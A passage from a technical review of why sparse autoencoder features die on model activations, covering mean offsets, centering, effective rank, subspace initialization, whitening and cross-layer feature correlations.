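This evidence is weaker than the count of 454 layers suggests, though. Layers of one model resemble each other, only 87 of the layers come from language models, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages are right. The test also covers only what happens before training, so a layer with a high γ may end up with few dead features if training revives them.

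When the percentages for dead-by-ReLU are wrong, they are usually too high. The derivation assumes a normally distributed signal, whose largest value over 100,000 tokens is about 4.3 standard deviations. In real activations, extreme values can be more common than in a normal distribution. At ESM3's layer 8, the largest signal for one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations, close to the prediction. At layer 29 it was 8.3, and the median of the largest signal over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. A feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead at layer 8 but not at layer 29.

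As a result, some layers of ESM3 and of ESM2-650M, another protein model, have 5 to 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU features than the formula predicts. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are, helps identify such layers. Simon and colleagues found the formula close when the average excess kurtosis of a layer's dimensions was below about 0.3. Above that, they treat its prediction as an upper bound.

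One published figure seems to contradict the formula more seriously. Simon and colleagues trained most of their ESM3 autoencoders on layer 24, which has a γ of about 8, so by the formula about 97% of the features should be dead at the start. But they say in their introduction that 83% of ESM3's features are dead "at initialization" without centering. With 8,192 features, about 240 would be live at 97% dead, and about 1,400 at 83%.

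The 83% figure probably describes the dictionary after training. According to the appendix, ESM3's layer 9 starts with about 98% of its features dead and falls to 83% after training. The starting share matches the formula, which gives 98% for the layer's γ of about 15. The introduction pairs the 83% with 98% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, and the appendix gives the same pair as the shares left after training. The introduction also specifies that neither figure involves auxiliary losses, which would be odd to mention if training hadn't begun. Elsewhere in the paper, a trained ESM3 dictionary has about 1,400 live features out of 8,192, which is again 83% dead.

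If the 83% did describe layer 24 at initialization, heavy tails alone probably couldn't explain it. Layer 24 is in the part of ESM3 where the tails are heaviest, but raising $C$ from 4.26 to 8 only lowers the prediction to about 92%, and reaching 83% would take a $C$ of nearly 12. The actual effect of heavy tails would be smaller than this, because a token with extreme values also raises the level that a feature must reach to enter the top 64.

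### Why training is slow to undo the damage

The autoencoder can easily represent a large average with its shared bias $b$. If $b$ reached $\mu$, all the shifts would disappear. Simon and colleagues tracked $b$ as it moved toward $\mu$ on artificial data and found that the two kinds of dead features recover at very different times.

At γ = 20, nearly all the dead-by-TopK features had revived by about 200,000 training steps. At first, TopK selects the same few features on every token. These features all point partly towards $\mu$, and because their decoder directions have length 1, they need large activations to reproduce a large average. This raises the activation that other features need to be selected. Once the selected features have learned to reproduce the average, their activations shrink, the threshold drops, and TopK begins to select features it had never selected before. Freezing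 the bias hardly changed the timing, so the bias is not essential to this process.

Even this faster recovery isn't very quick. At 4,096 examples per step, 200,000 steps use about 800 million examples, which is as many tokens as Wang and colleagues used for each of their Llama dictionaries.

The dead-by-ReLU features could revive only as the bias moved toward $\mu$. For γ up to 5, the bias moved about 99% of the way within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20 it had moved about 90% of the way after 2 million steps, and at γ = 30 and above only 50 to 70%. In the runs with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of the features were still dead at the end.

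The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient on an encoder direction contains the factor $x-b$, which is large when the average is large, so a small change to the weights changes the pre-activation a lot. A change to the bias is not amplified in this way, so features learn to reproduce the average long before the bias does. Second, once they have, little error is left to move the bias further. When Simon and colleagues trained only the bias, it covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after 1 million steps when the features trained as usual.

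This makes recovery depend on the actual length of $\mu$ as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% dead features, but $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

AlphaFold3's mean activation is too large for the bias to reach in 100,000 steps at any learning rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations. At the highest, 0.001, Adam can move each bias entry by about 100 in that many steps. AlphaFold3's activations have 384 dimensions, so even if the mean were spread evenly over all of them, each entry would have to move by about 4,100. In their AlphaFold3 run, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

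Dividing all activations by a constant would shorten that distance without changing γ. Simon and colleagues tried a related method on ESM3's layer 24, normalising each token's activation and rescaling it to a standard length. This normalisation left about 20% of the features dead, compared with about 75% without it, but the resulting dictionary recovered fewer biological concepts than the one trained on unnormalised activations.

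The recovery of dead-by-TopK features also makes other features dead-by-ReLU. As the activations of the winning features shrink, some pre-activations fall below zero on every input. At γ = 8, this effect was negligible. At γ = 14, the share of dead-by-TopK features fell by 52 percentage points during the main recovery period, while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 15. At γ = 30, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 32 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 31, so the total hardly changed even though many individual features changed state. Similarly, in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76.

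This explains how AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, reduced the number of dead-by-ReLU features even though it gives no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is negative. Simon and colleagues found that it doesn't make the bias learn faster either. It mainly prevents new deaths. Features that rank too low to be selected but are still sometimes positive receive a gradient, which helps them stay above zero while the others shrink. On the artificial data, this worked up to a γ of about 20 but not at 30, where most dead-by-ReLU features had been dead from the start. Someone who sees AuxK fail on a layer should therefore measure γ before raising the AuxK coefficient.

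### Starting the bias in the right place

Setting the shared bias to the mean activation $\mu$ before training, instead of leaving it to be learned, removes the shift because the pre-activation becomes $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$. This adds no computation at runtime, since the autoencoder already subtracts its bias and adds it back.

It only works if the encoder subtracts that bias. Some autoencoders compute $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ and use the shared bias only in the reconstruction. For those, one can subtract the centre from the data or start each entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ at $-w_i\cdot\mu$. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which chooses each encoder bias so that its feature is active on a set fraction of the data, has much the same effect, because such a bias has to offset the feature's own shift.

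The obvious choice of centre is the arithmetic mean, and in 15 of the 19 models it would have served just as well. In the other four, a few tokens with enormous activations drag the mean away from where most tokens are. Simon and colleagues counted dead features before training at the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

| Model and layer | Geometric median | Arithmetic mean | No centering |
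|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 0.0% | 88.3% | 34.5% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 0.0% | 89.0% | 55.1% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 0.0% | 91.7% | 57.6% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 2.3% | 59.0% | 87.6% |

In three of the four, centering on the arithmetic mean was worse than not centering at all. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A very distant activation influences it no more than a nearby one, so a handful of distant activations barely move it.

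An iterative method called Weiszfeld's algorithm finds this point. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which uses it to start the decoder bias of its autoencoders, gives the steps. Begin at the ordinary mean, weight each activation by one over its distance from the current point, take the weighted average as the new point, and repeat until the total distance stops falling:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j x_j/\lVert x_j-m\rVert}{\sum_j 1/\lVert x_j-m\rVert}.$$

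Simon and colleagues needed only 500 tokens for this.

The idea of starting the bias near the center of the activations is much older than the explanation for why it helps. Gao and colleagues started their bias at the geometric median in 2024 and credited the idea to Bricken and colleagues. Practice still varies. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the average of the training activations before training, while *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) starts the shared bias at zero. Starting at zero is risky for protein models because several of them have a high γ.

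### What centering gains

On artificial data with γ = 40, centering kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training. The untreated autoencoder hadn't recovered after 2 million steps, and adding AuxK lowered the share only after about 800,000 steps. The centered dictionary also found the true directions, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.38 without centering.

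At layer 24 of ESM3, the centered autoencoder started with almost no dead features and stayed that way, while AuxK without centering got no lower than about 25%. Simon and colleagues then checked 187 known biological concepts from a protein database and counted those for which at least one feature was a good detector, with an F1 score above 0.7. They used $k = 16$ for this comparison:

| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found, no centering | Concepts found, centered |
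|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary with 2,048 features found 100 concepts, while an untreated one four times as large found 73. Simon and colleagues take this as evidence that centering also makes the surviving features more useful. But the centered dictionary may have found more concepts only because fewer of its features were dead, and the table doesn't include the number of live features in each dictionary.

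Centering also improved coherence scores, which measure how similar each feature's strongest inputs are to one another. On ESM3, about 5,000 of the 8,192 centered features scored above zero, compared with about 1,500 without centering. The remaining 3,000 or so centered features had no measurable coherence, even though few of them were dead.

Centering also helps with other selection rules. With JumpReLU, it reduced the dead share from about 63% to zero on DINOv2-L, a vision model, while keeping the number of active features on target. On AlphaFold3, however, the centered JumpReLU autoencoder reached zero only by activating more than 640 features per input, when the target was 64. Few features stay dead at that density, so the dead share is hard to interpret without the number of active features.

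In their paper, Simon and colleagues claim only that centering, which subtracts the mean activation, eliminates the feature deaths caused by the mean. They write more broadly in their lay summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, that the fix "eliminates death across every model we tested". Yet after they centered the activations of Evo1, a DNA model, 73% of features were still dead before training, because those activations vary along very few directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can still carry 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of language models after the mean is subtracted. Centering doesn't reduce this variance because it subtracts the same constant from every activation.

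Centering may be worthwhile even when γ is low. It made little difference to GPT-2 and Pythia in the main comparison by Simon and colleagues, but they had picked the best learning rate for each method. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) suggests that centering matters more when the learning rate is chosen less carefully. It reports an offset of 0.904 for its GPT-2 activations, apparently on the same scale as γ. At that value, the formula would predict about 1% dead features in a dictionary with 8,192 features and $k = 64$. At a learning rate of 0.003, 40.7% of the features were dead after training, compared with 0.5% when the average was removed.

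Most of those features must have died during training, so even a moderate mean seems to make features more likely to die. One plausible reason is that each update changes the encoder direction partly along $\mu$, which moves the pre-activation by a similar amount on every token. An overly large step can then push the pre-activation below zero on all of them. The runs were short, used no remedies such as resampling, and included one unexplained result, so the exact numbers may not hold in other settings. But centering takes so little compute that this evidence is enough to justify doing it by default.

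### Similar features or a large average?

The same mechanism casts doubt on the clearest evidence for Chaudhry and colleagues' theory that features starve when their directions are too similar. The true directions in their artificial data all share a component, so if the coefficients that multiply them are always positive, making the directions more similar also raises the mean activation.

They are always positive. Each sample combines 16 of 1,024 directions, with activations drawn evenly from between 1 and 3. Chaudhry and colleagues describe no centering of the data, and they start the decoder bias at zero. From these settings one can work out γ at each level of similarity $\rho$ that they used. The activations on a sample add up to 32 on average, so the shared part contributes an average of length $32\sqrt\rho$. The variance comes from which directions are present and how strong they are:

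| Similarity $\rho$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.6 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 26.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 30.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

So similarity and γ rise together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The average alone roughly predicts what Chaudhry and colleagues observed. For an autoencoder with 1,024 features at $\rho = 0.9$, the TopK formula gives about 95% dead before training with $k = 16$ and about 90% with $k = 32$. They found 97.7% and 96.5% after training. Their own method, the elastic net, has no ranking, so the ReLU formula applies and gives about 30%, compared with the 41% they found. Much of the elastic net's advantage over TopK on this data could therefore come from the lack of a ranking, regardless of how its penalty terms affect similar features.

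This doesn't refute the theory. TopK also left some features dead at $\rho = 0$, where the average is negligible. In Pythia-70M, Simon and colleagues found only 3.6% of features dead before training at layer 2, without centering, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues found 13.9% dead after training at layer 3, with the same ratio of $k$ to width. Something other than the starting average probably killed most of the features at layer 3, and similarity is one candidate. Chaudhry and colleagues also found 80 to 88% dead under TopK in Llama-3.1-8B, but they don't report the average activation there, so how much it contributed is unknown.

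Two more runs on the artificial data would help separate the effect of similarity from that of the average. The first would keep the similarity at 0.9 and subtract the average from the data before training. If nearly all of TopK's features still died, similarity would be enough to kill them. The second would set the similarity to zero and add a constant vector of length 74, which brings γ back to about 9. If as many features died as before, the average would be enough to kill them.

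Randomly flipping the sign of each activation vector would also remove the mean, but it would spoil the test. The part the activations share would average to zero but still vary strongly between samples, putting about 90% of the variance along one direction. Variance this concentrated can kill features under TopK even when the mean is zero.

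## Testing whether activations use only part of their space

Centering shifts a layer's activations so their mean is zero, but it doesn't change how they spread around that mean. Activations in a layer with 4,096 dimensions could vary along 4,096 perpendicular directions. In some layers, though, they vary mostly along a handful, so random feature directions are poorly aligned with most of the variation.

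### Counting the directions in use

To see how the variation is spread, take a large sample of activations, subtract their mean and make each one a row of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each has a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is proportional to the standard deviation along that direction. Wang and colleagues turn the singular values into shares of their total, compute the entropy of the shares, and take its exponential:

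$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}.$$

With four equal singular values, each share is 1/4, the entropy is $\ln 4$, and the effective rank is 4. With singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first share is 77% and the others are about 8% each. The entropy drops to 0.79 and the effective rank to about 2.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because it counts every direction with a non-zero singular value, however small.

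Simon and colleagues apply layer normalisation to each token, then use the same formula on the variances, which are proportional to the squared singular values. Squaring gives the strong directions more weight. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 become 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 2.2 to 1.18. The two versions can differ much more in a large layer. If the singular values of a 4,096-dimensional layer fell in proportion to $k^{-0.6}$, its effective rank would be about 63% of the dimension by the first version and about 3% by the second. A threshold from one paper therefore doesn't apply to numbers computed with the other paper's method.

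### Why random features lose

Let $u_j$ be the principal components and $\lambda_j$ the variances along them. The variance of a feature's pre-activation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a_i) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)^2 .$$

If the $\lambda_j$ are similar, every random encoder direction captures about the same variance, and all features have a fair chance of ranking among the top $k$. If one component has almost all the variance, the pre-activation is roughly $t(x)\,(w_i\cdot u_1)$, where $t(x)$ is the input's position along that component. The top $k$ features are then those with the largest $w_i\cdot u_1$ when $t$ is positive, and those with the most negative when $t$ is negative. In this extreme case, at most 128 features in a dictionary of 8,192 with $k = 64$ can be active, so at least 98% are dead.

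A feature can be outranked this way even if its variance isn't small. Suppose many features follow the first component with a weight of 0.05 and another follows it with a weight of 0.04. The weaker feature peaks on the same inputs as the stronger ones, but lower, so it never outranks them.

These deaths come from unequal variance among the directions in use. Unused directions alone do much less harm. If a layer used 2,500 of its 4,096 directions equally and the rest not at all, the standard deviations of random features' pre-activations would differ by only about 1%, so the features would start with nearly equal chances of activating.

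### Attention outputs

Wang and colleagues measured effective rank on 10 million activations per site. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output's effective rank is about 60% of the dimension, against about 90% for the MLP output and the residual stream. The measurement is very stable, with five separate samples giving an average of 2,523 out of 4,096 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

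They also tested how many directions the model needs by keeping only the strongest components of the activations and measuring how well the model still predicted text. Keeping 39.1% of the directions in the attention output recovered over 99% of the prediction performance lost when the whole output is set to zero. Recovering the same share required 95.3% of the directions in the MLP output and 96.9% in the residual stream.

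The pattern is fairly general, but it has exceptions. These are the effective ranks for the middle layers of some other models:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, general text | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, general text | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
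| Qwen3-4B, general text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

The attention output is below the MLP output in every row, but the residual stream is lowest in the last two. Wang and colleagues mention that residual streams can have a low rank on narrow datasets, which fits the result on code. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which they measured on general text. So a residual-stream dictionary needs its own check.

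Their explanation for the attention outputs starts from how a model combines its attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, and each produces 128 numbers per token. Placed side by side, these form a vector $Z$ of 4,096 numbers, which a learned matrix $W^O$ maps to the attention output $O = ZW^O$. For any direction $e$ of length 1 in the output, let $v = W^O e$. The variance along $e$ is then

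$$\operatorname{Var}(Oe) = \operatorname{Var}\!\left(Z\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)\times \lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

The output can vary little along $e$ either because the heads vary little in the matching direction or because $W^O$ shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues plotted both factors. Along the strongest directions, the output's singular values follow those of the heads. The drop among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W^O$.

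They suggest that $W^O$ does this because the heads overlap. If all 32 heads wrote into separate sets of 128 directions, they would fill all 4,096. If two heads write into the same 128, the pair fills 128 instead of 256. This is only an intuition, because their mathematics gives an upper bound on the number of directions that would hold with or without overlap. The finding about $W^O$ is better supported. Training matched dictionaries on $Z$ and $O$ in one model would show whether $W^O$ also adds dead features.

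### Does low rank kill features?

In the released Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, the sites with low effective rank are also the ones with many dead features, namely the attention outputs of all 32 layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. The two MLP outputs strengthen the evidence because they show that the relation isn't just a difference between attention and everything else.

Within one site, effective rank predicts the dead share much less well. For the newer dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained, the residual streams at layers 7, 15 and 23 have effective ranks of 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634, all within 1.5% of each other. Yet their dead shares can range from 0.3% to 46% at the same width and $k$. For attention outputs, the effective rank rises with depth, from 2,351 to 2,506 to 2,654. Their dead shares follow the order that effective rank would predict at $k = 32$ but not at $k = 128$.

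The correlation also doesn't rule out other causes. Wang and colleagues started all biases at zero and don't report how large the mean activations are, so a large mean could account for some of the dead features. They call low rank a key cause in their conclusion, but in their discussion they say the causal mechanism is unresolved and name training dynamics and competition between features as candidates.

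Competition at the start of training may not be enough to explain the dead features in attention outputs, since it depends on how unequal the 60% of directions in use are, and leaving the other 40% empty would hardly change it. Another possible cause is that random features are inefficient. A random decoder direction has about 40% of its squared length in the empty directions, where anything it adds to the reconstruction is error. Even with the best possible activation, it removes about 40% less error than a direction that lies wholly among the ones in use. The first features to turn towards the useful directions would then have an advantage over the rest.

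### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues' remedy places all features in the useful directions before training starts:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the strongest $d_{\text{init}}$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. Their default is 768 out of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder directions as usual.
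4. Project each one onto the chosen subspace by replacing $v_i$ with $VV^\top v_i$.
5. Copy the decoder directions to the encoder.

Training then proceeds as usual, and features can leave the subspace. The only extra computation is a single decomposition. Any $d_{\text{init}}$ from 256 to 2,048 worked on Llama's layer 15. With the default setting, projection shortens the directions to about 43% of their original length, but Wang and colleagues found that the starting length matters little within a reasonable range.

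These are the numbers of dead features in attention-output dictionaries with 32,768 features:

| Model and layer | TopK | TopK with AuxK | TopK with subspace initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

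AuxK did about as well as subspace initialization in most rows and much better at Llama's layer 7, where Wang and colleagues suspect that 768 directions were too many for the layer's low effective rank. Subspace initialization gave the lowest reconstruction error in all five rows, though often by a small margin. In a blind reading of 100 features, there was no significant difference in how clear their meanings were with and without subspace initialization.

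This experiment changes only the starting directions, so it shows that they matter, which a correlation between layers cannot do. In one control, projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so the gain depends on choosing the right directions. In another, the method helped very little on the residual stream at layer 15, which is close to full rank.

The random-subspace control still doesn't separate the effect of low rank from that of a large mean. After the projection, a feature's constant shift depends only on the part of the mean that lies inside the subspace. If most of the mean lies outside, the projection removes most of the shift while keeping most of the signal, so it partly acts as centering. The control can't rule this out, because projecting onto a random subspace shrinks the shift and the signal by about the same factor. Centering the attention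 outputs while keeping ordinary random directions would distinguish the two explanations. If most of the dead features disappeared, the mean would be the main cause.

### The part played by SparseAdam

The best-known result for this method is a fall from 87% to under 1% dead features in a dictionary of 1 million features, again on the attention output of layer 15. Wang and colleagues got below 1% only when they combined subspace initialization with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer. With subspace initialization alone, many features at that width were still dead, more than with AuxK. Its reconstruction error was lower, however, so the extra features that AuxK kept alive evidently contributed little.

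Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and sets the size of each step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. In standard Adam, both averages decay towards zero while a feature is silent, although Wang and colleagues say the stored momentum builds up. The harm comes from how the averages recover. With the usual settings, one new gradient $g$ after thousands of silent steps makes the first average $0.1g$ and the second $0.001g^2$. The next step is then $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate, and the leftover momentum moves the weight a total of about 30 times the learning rate, even if the feature immediately goes silent again. One activation can therefore push a rare feature a long way, possibly below the level it needs to activate again.

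SparseAdam updates a weight and its averages only when the gradient is non-zero. A feature's averages therefore stay the same while it is inactive, so its next step has a normal size and its weights don't drift afterwards. Rare features are common in very wide dictionaries, which fits the finding that the optimizer matters most there. A run with SparseAdam and ordinary random directions would show how much of the improvement depends on the subspace.

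Subspace initialization also gave little benefit with popular training schedules that start with many active features per token and gradually reduce the number, as in *Llama Scope* and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. The features drift out of the subspace during the early phase. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend reducing the activations to their strongest components and training on those until the number of active features reaches its target, then folding the reduction into the autoencoder's weights and continuing in the full space.

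### An extreme case

Evo1, a DNA model, concentrates its variance far more than the other models Simon and colleagues tested. Four of its 4,096 principal components at layer 14 hold 99% of the variance. Before training, 96% of the features in their autoencoder were dead. Centering reduced this to 73%, and training to about 58%.

The features still dead after centering were all dead-by-TopK, because competition for the TopK slots remained unequal. The live features' pre-activations had a median variance 2.9 times that of the dead features'. Variance did not sharply separate live from dead features, because some dead features with moderate variance followed the same few components as stronger features and always lost to them.

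Simon and colleagues then looked for the same problem elsewhere, taking the layer of each of their 19 models that had the most dead features after centering. These counts are from before training, with 8,192 features and $k = 64$, and the effective ranks use variances:

| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of dimension | Dead after centering |
|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 73.0% |
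| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85% | 0.5% |
| The 11 other models | 2.85% to 45.5% | At most 1.0% |

They conclude that centering alone is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. Their table supports a weaker rule, because no layer above 2% had a serious problem, but three of the eight layers below 2% did not have one either. When the effective rank is low, it therefore makes sense to count dead features after centering and before applying any further remedy. Milder cases may not need one, since Simon and colleagues say death rates of 20 to 25% can fall to near zero during training.

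### Whitening or subspace initialization?

PCA whitening changes the activations so that every direction has the same variance. If the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances, the autoencoder trains on

$$x' = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top(x-\mu).$$

This brought the share of dead features before training to zero in all 19 models. A simpler method, rescaling each original dimension to unit variance, reduced the share on Evo1 only to 49%. Rescaling leaves the correlations between dimensions in place, so a few strong components can still dominate.

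Whitening changes what the autoencoder optimises. An error along a direction with a thousandth of the variance now counts a thousand times as much as before, so the dictionary has to use features for directions that barely affect ordinary reconstruction. This might be desirable. Simon and colleagues cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening improved feature quality on a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. But if the high-variance directions hold most of the structure worth finding, whitening wastes features on the others.

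Partial whitening is a possible compromise. When Simon and colleagues replaced each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, the dead features on Evo1 disappeared by $\alpha \approx 0.6$. At that setting, a direction that started with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much. They tested this only before training, so it is unclear how well such a dictionary would train.

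Whitening also affects later comparisons of weights between layers. An encoder direction $w'$ learned on whitened activations corresponds to $U\Lambda^{-1/2}w'$ in the original space, while a decoder direction $v'$ corresponds to $U\Lambda^{1/2}v'$. An encoder and a decoder direction that were identical in training can therefore point in quite different directions after conversion.

Subspace initialization avoids these problems because it doesn't change the data. Wang and colleagues recommend it for strongly low-rank activations, but Simon and colleagues found that it doesn't meaningfully help in the worst cases at any recommended setting. On Evo1, the strongest 768 directions still include the few that dominate, so the competition inside the subspace is just as unequal. The method produced few dead features only with $d_{\text{init}}$ at 1 or 2. These settings start every feature along the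 same line or in the same plane, respectively, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

The two findings are compatible, because the method removes weak directions but leaves the strong ones unequal. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference to effective rank, which is 1,000 to 2,400 in Wang and colleagues' attention outputs and 3 to 31 in their own problem layers. Those numbers come from the two formulas, so the gap is exaggerated. But Evo1 is an extreme case by any measure, and whitening is the better-supported remedy there. Only subspace initialization has been tested on Llama's attention outputs, and it works well.

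### Do MLP nonlinearities leave space unused?

Cunningham and colleagues proposed an early version of the unused-space idea in 2023. Their residual-stream dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some features died, but dictionaries trained on neurons inside the MLP had many dead features even with the sparsity penalty at zero. The researchers suggested that the MLP's nonlinearity leaves a large part of the space unused, so a feature can easily get stuck where it hardly ever activates.

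ReLU neurons are a simple example of activations that use only part of their space, because their outputs are never negative. With 2,048 neurons, there are $2^{2048}$ possible combinations of signs, each defining a region of the space, and the activations lie in just one of these regions. A feature whose encoder weights are all negative can never have a positive pre-activation unless a bias raises it.

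About half of a random feature's weights are positive, though, so it responds whenever the right neurons are active. The formula for dead-by-ReLU features also predicts that almost no features start out dead if every neuron is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, because the mean activation is then only about 0.7 times the spread. Sparser neurons would usually make that ratio smaller. Non-negative activations can therefore explain many dead features only if some neurons also have large, steady values, or if training pushes features into the unused regions.

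*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, by Wild and Anderson (2024), shows how much of the available space one such model uses. They trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer and counted the active ones:

| Layer | Active on an average token | Active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
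| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

A sample of 8,192 tokens is small, but many of the silent neurons were unused. After 5% of training, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that was silent in one batch. This removed about 30% of the neurons and made no statistical difference to the model's final accuracy.

In these figures, the first layer leaves by far the most space unused, so under the conjecture its dictionary should have the most dead features. Cunningham and colleagues found the opposite. However, the two results come from different models, and Wild and Anderson studied only small ones with ReLU neurons. The share of neurons in use at layer 0 also ranged from 13% to 37% depending on the learning rate. Still, unused neurons alone seem to be a poor predictor of dead features. A better test would measure the mean, the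 effective rank and the number of dead features on the same neurons, in every layer.

### An order of checks for each layer

It makes sense to check a layer's mean first, then its effective rank, and then the training settings.

1. **Measure γ**, the ratio of the mean activation to the spread, and center the activations. This has to come before the effective rank, because an uncentered mean looks like one enormous direction. At γ = 8, it would count for 64 times as much as all the real variation together. After centering, count the features that are dead before training.
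2. **Measure the effective rank of the centered activations**, using variances and layer-normalised tokens so that the 2% threshold applies. The sample needs more tokens than the effective rank it is meant to detect. For 4,096 dimensions, 2% is about 82, so a few thousand tokens from many documents are enough. If the value is below 2% and the count from the first step is still high, try whitening.
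3. **Look at the training settings** if both measurements are fine and few features are dead at the start. Those settings are the likely cause of any deaths that come later.

Simon and colleagues worked on residual streams and didn't test the 2% threshold on attention outputs, so a value above it doesn't guarantee that an attention dictionary will train well. If a short run leaves many features dead despite centering, the next step is to repeat it with subspace initialization and with AuxK, and compare the reconstruction errors and dead counts.

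## Measuring connections by joint activation

The least compute-intensive way to look for connections between layers is to run text through the model and record which features are active on the same tokens. Dead features are never active, so this method finds no connections for them and can make two layers look less related than they are. Rarely active features can have the opposite effect, because two features that were each active only once, on the same token, get a perfect score.

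Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, applied the method to all of GPT-2 small. They took the dictionaries from Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which have 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, and ran them on 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about 600 million pairs for each pair of neighbouring layers. Storing all the activations would have meant keeping about 3 trillion numbers, so they processed small batches and kept only running totals. Computing the correlations requires only the sum and sum of squares for each feature, plus the sum of products for each pair.

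### What a dead feature does to each measure

They scored each pair in four ways. Let $u$ be a feature in one layer and $d$ a feature in the next. The first measure, Pearson correlation, uses the size of their activations on each token $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (z_u(t)-\bar z_u)(z_d(t)-\bar z_d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_u(t)-\bar z_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z_d(t)-\bar z_d)^2}} .$$

The other three only use whether each feature is active, which here means reaching at least 20% of its own maximum. If $u$ is active on $n_u$ tokens, $d$ on $n_d$, and both on $n_{ud}$, then

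$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u+n_d-n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}.$$

For example, if $u$ is active on 100 tokens, $d$ on 40 and both on 30, the Jaccard similarity is 0.27. The sufficiency is 0.30, because $d$ is active on 30% of $u$'s tokens. The necessity is 0.75, because $u$ is active on 75% of $d$'s tokens.

A high score doesn't prove that $u$ causes $d$ to activate. Balcells and colleagues checked this by switching off upstream features in a sample of pairs and recording how much the downstream features changed. The average change was larger for pairs with higher scores, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard.

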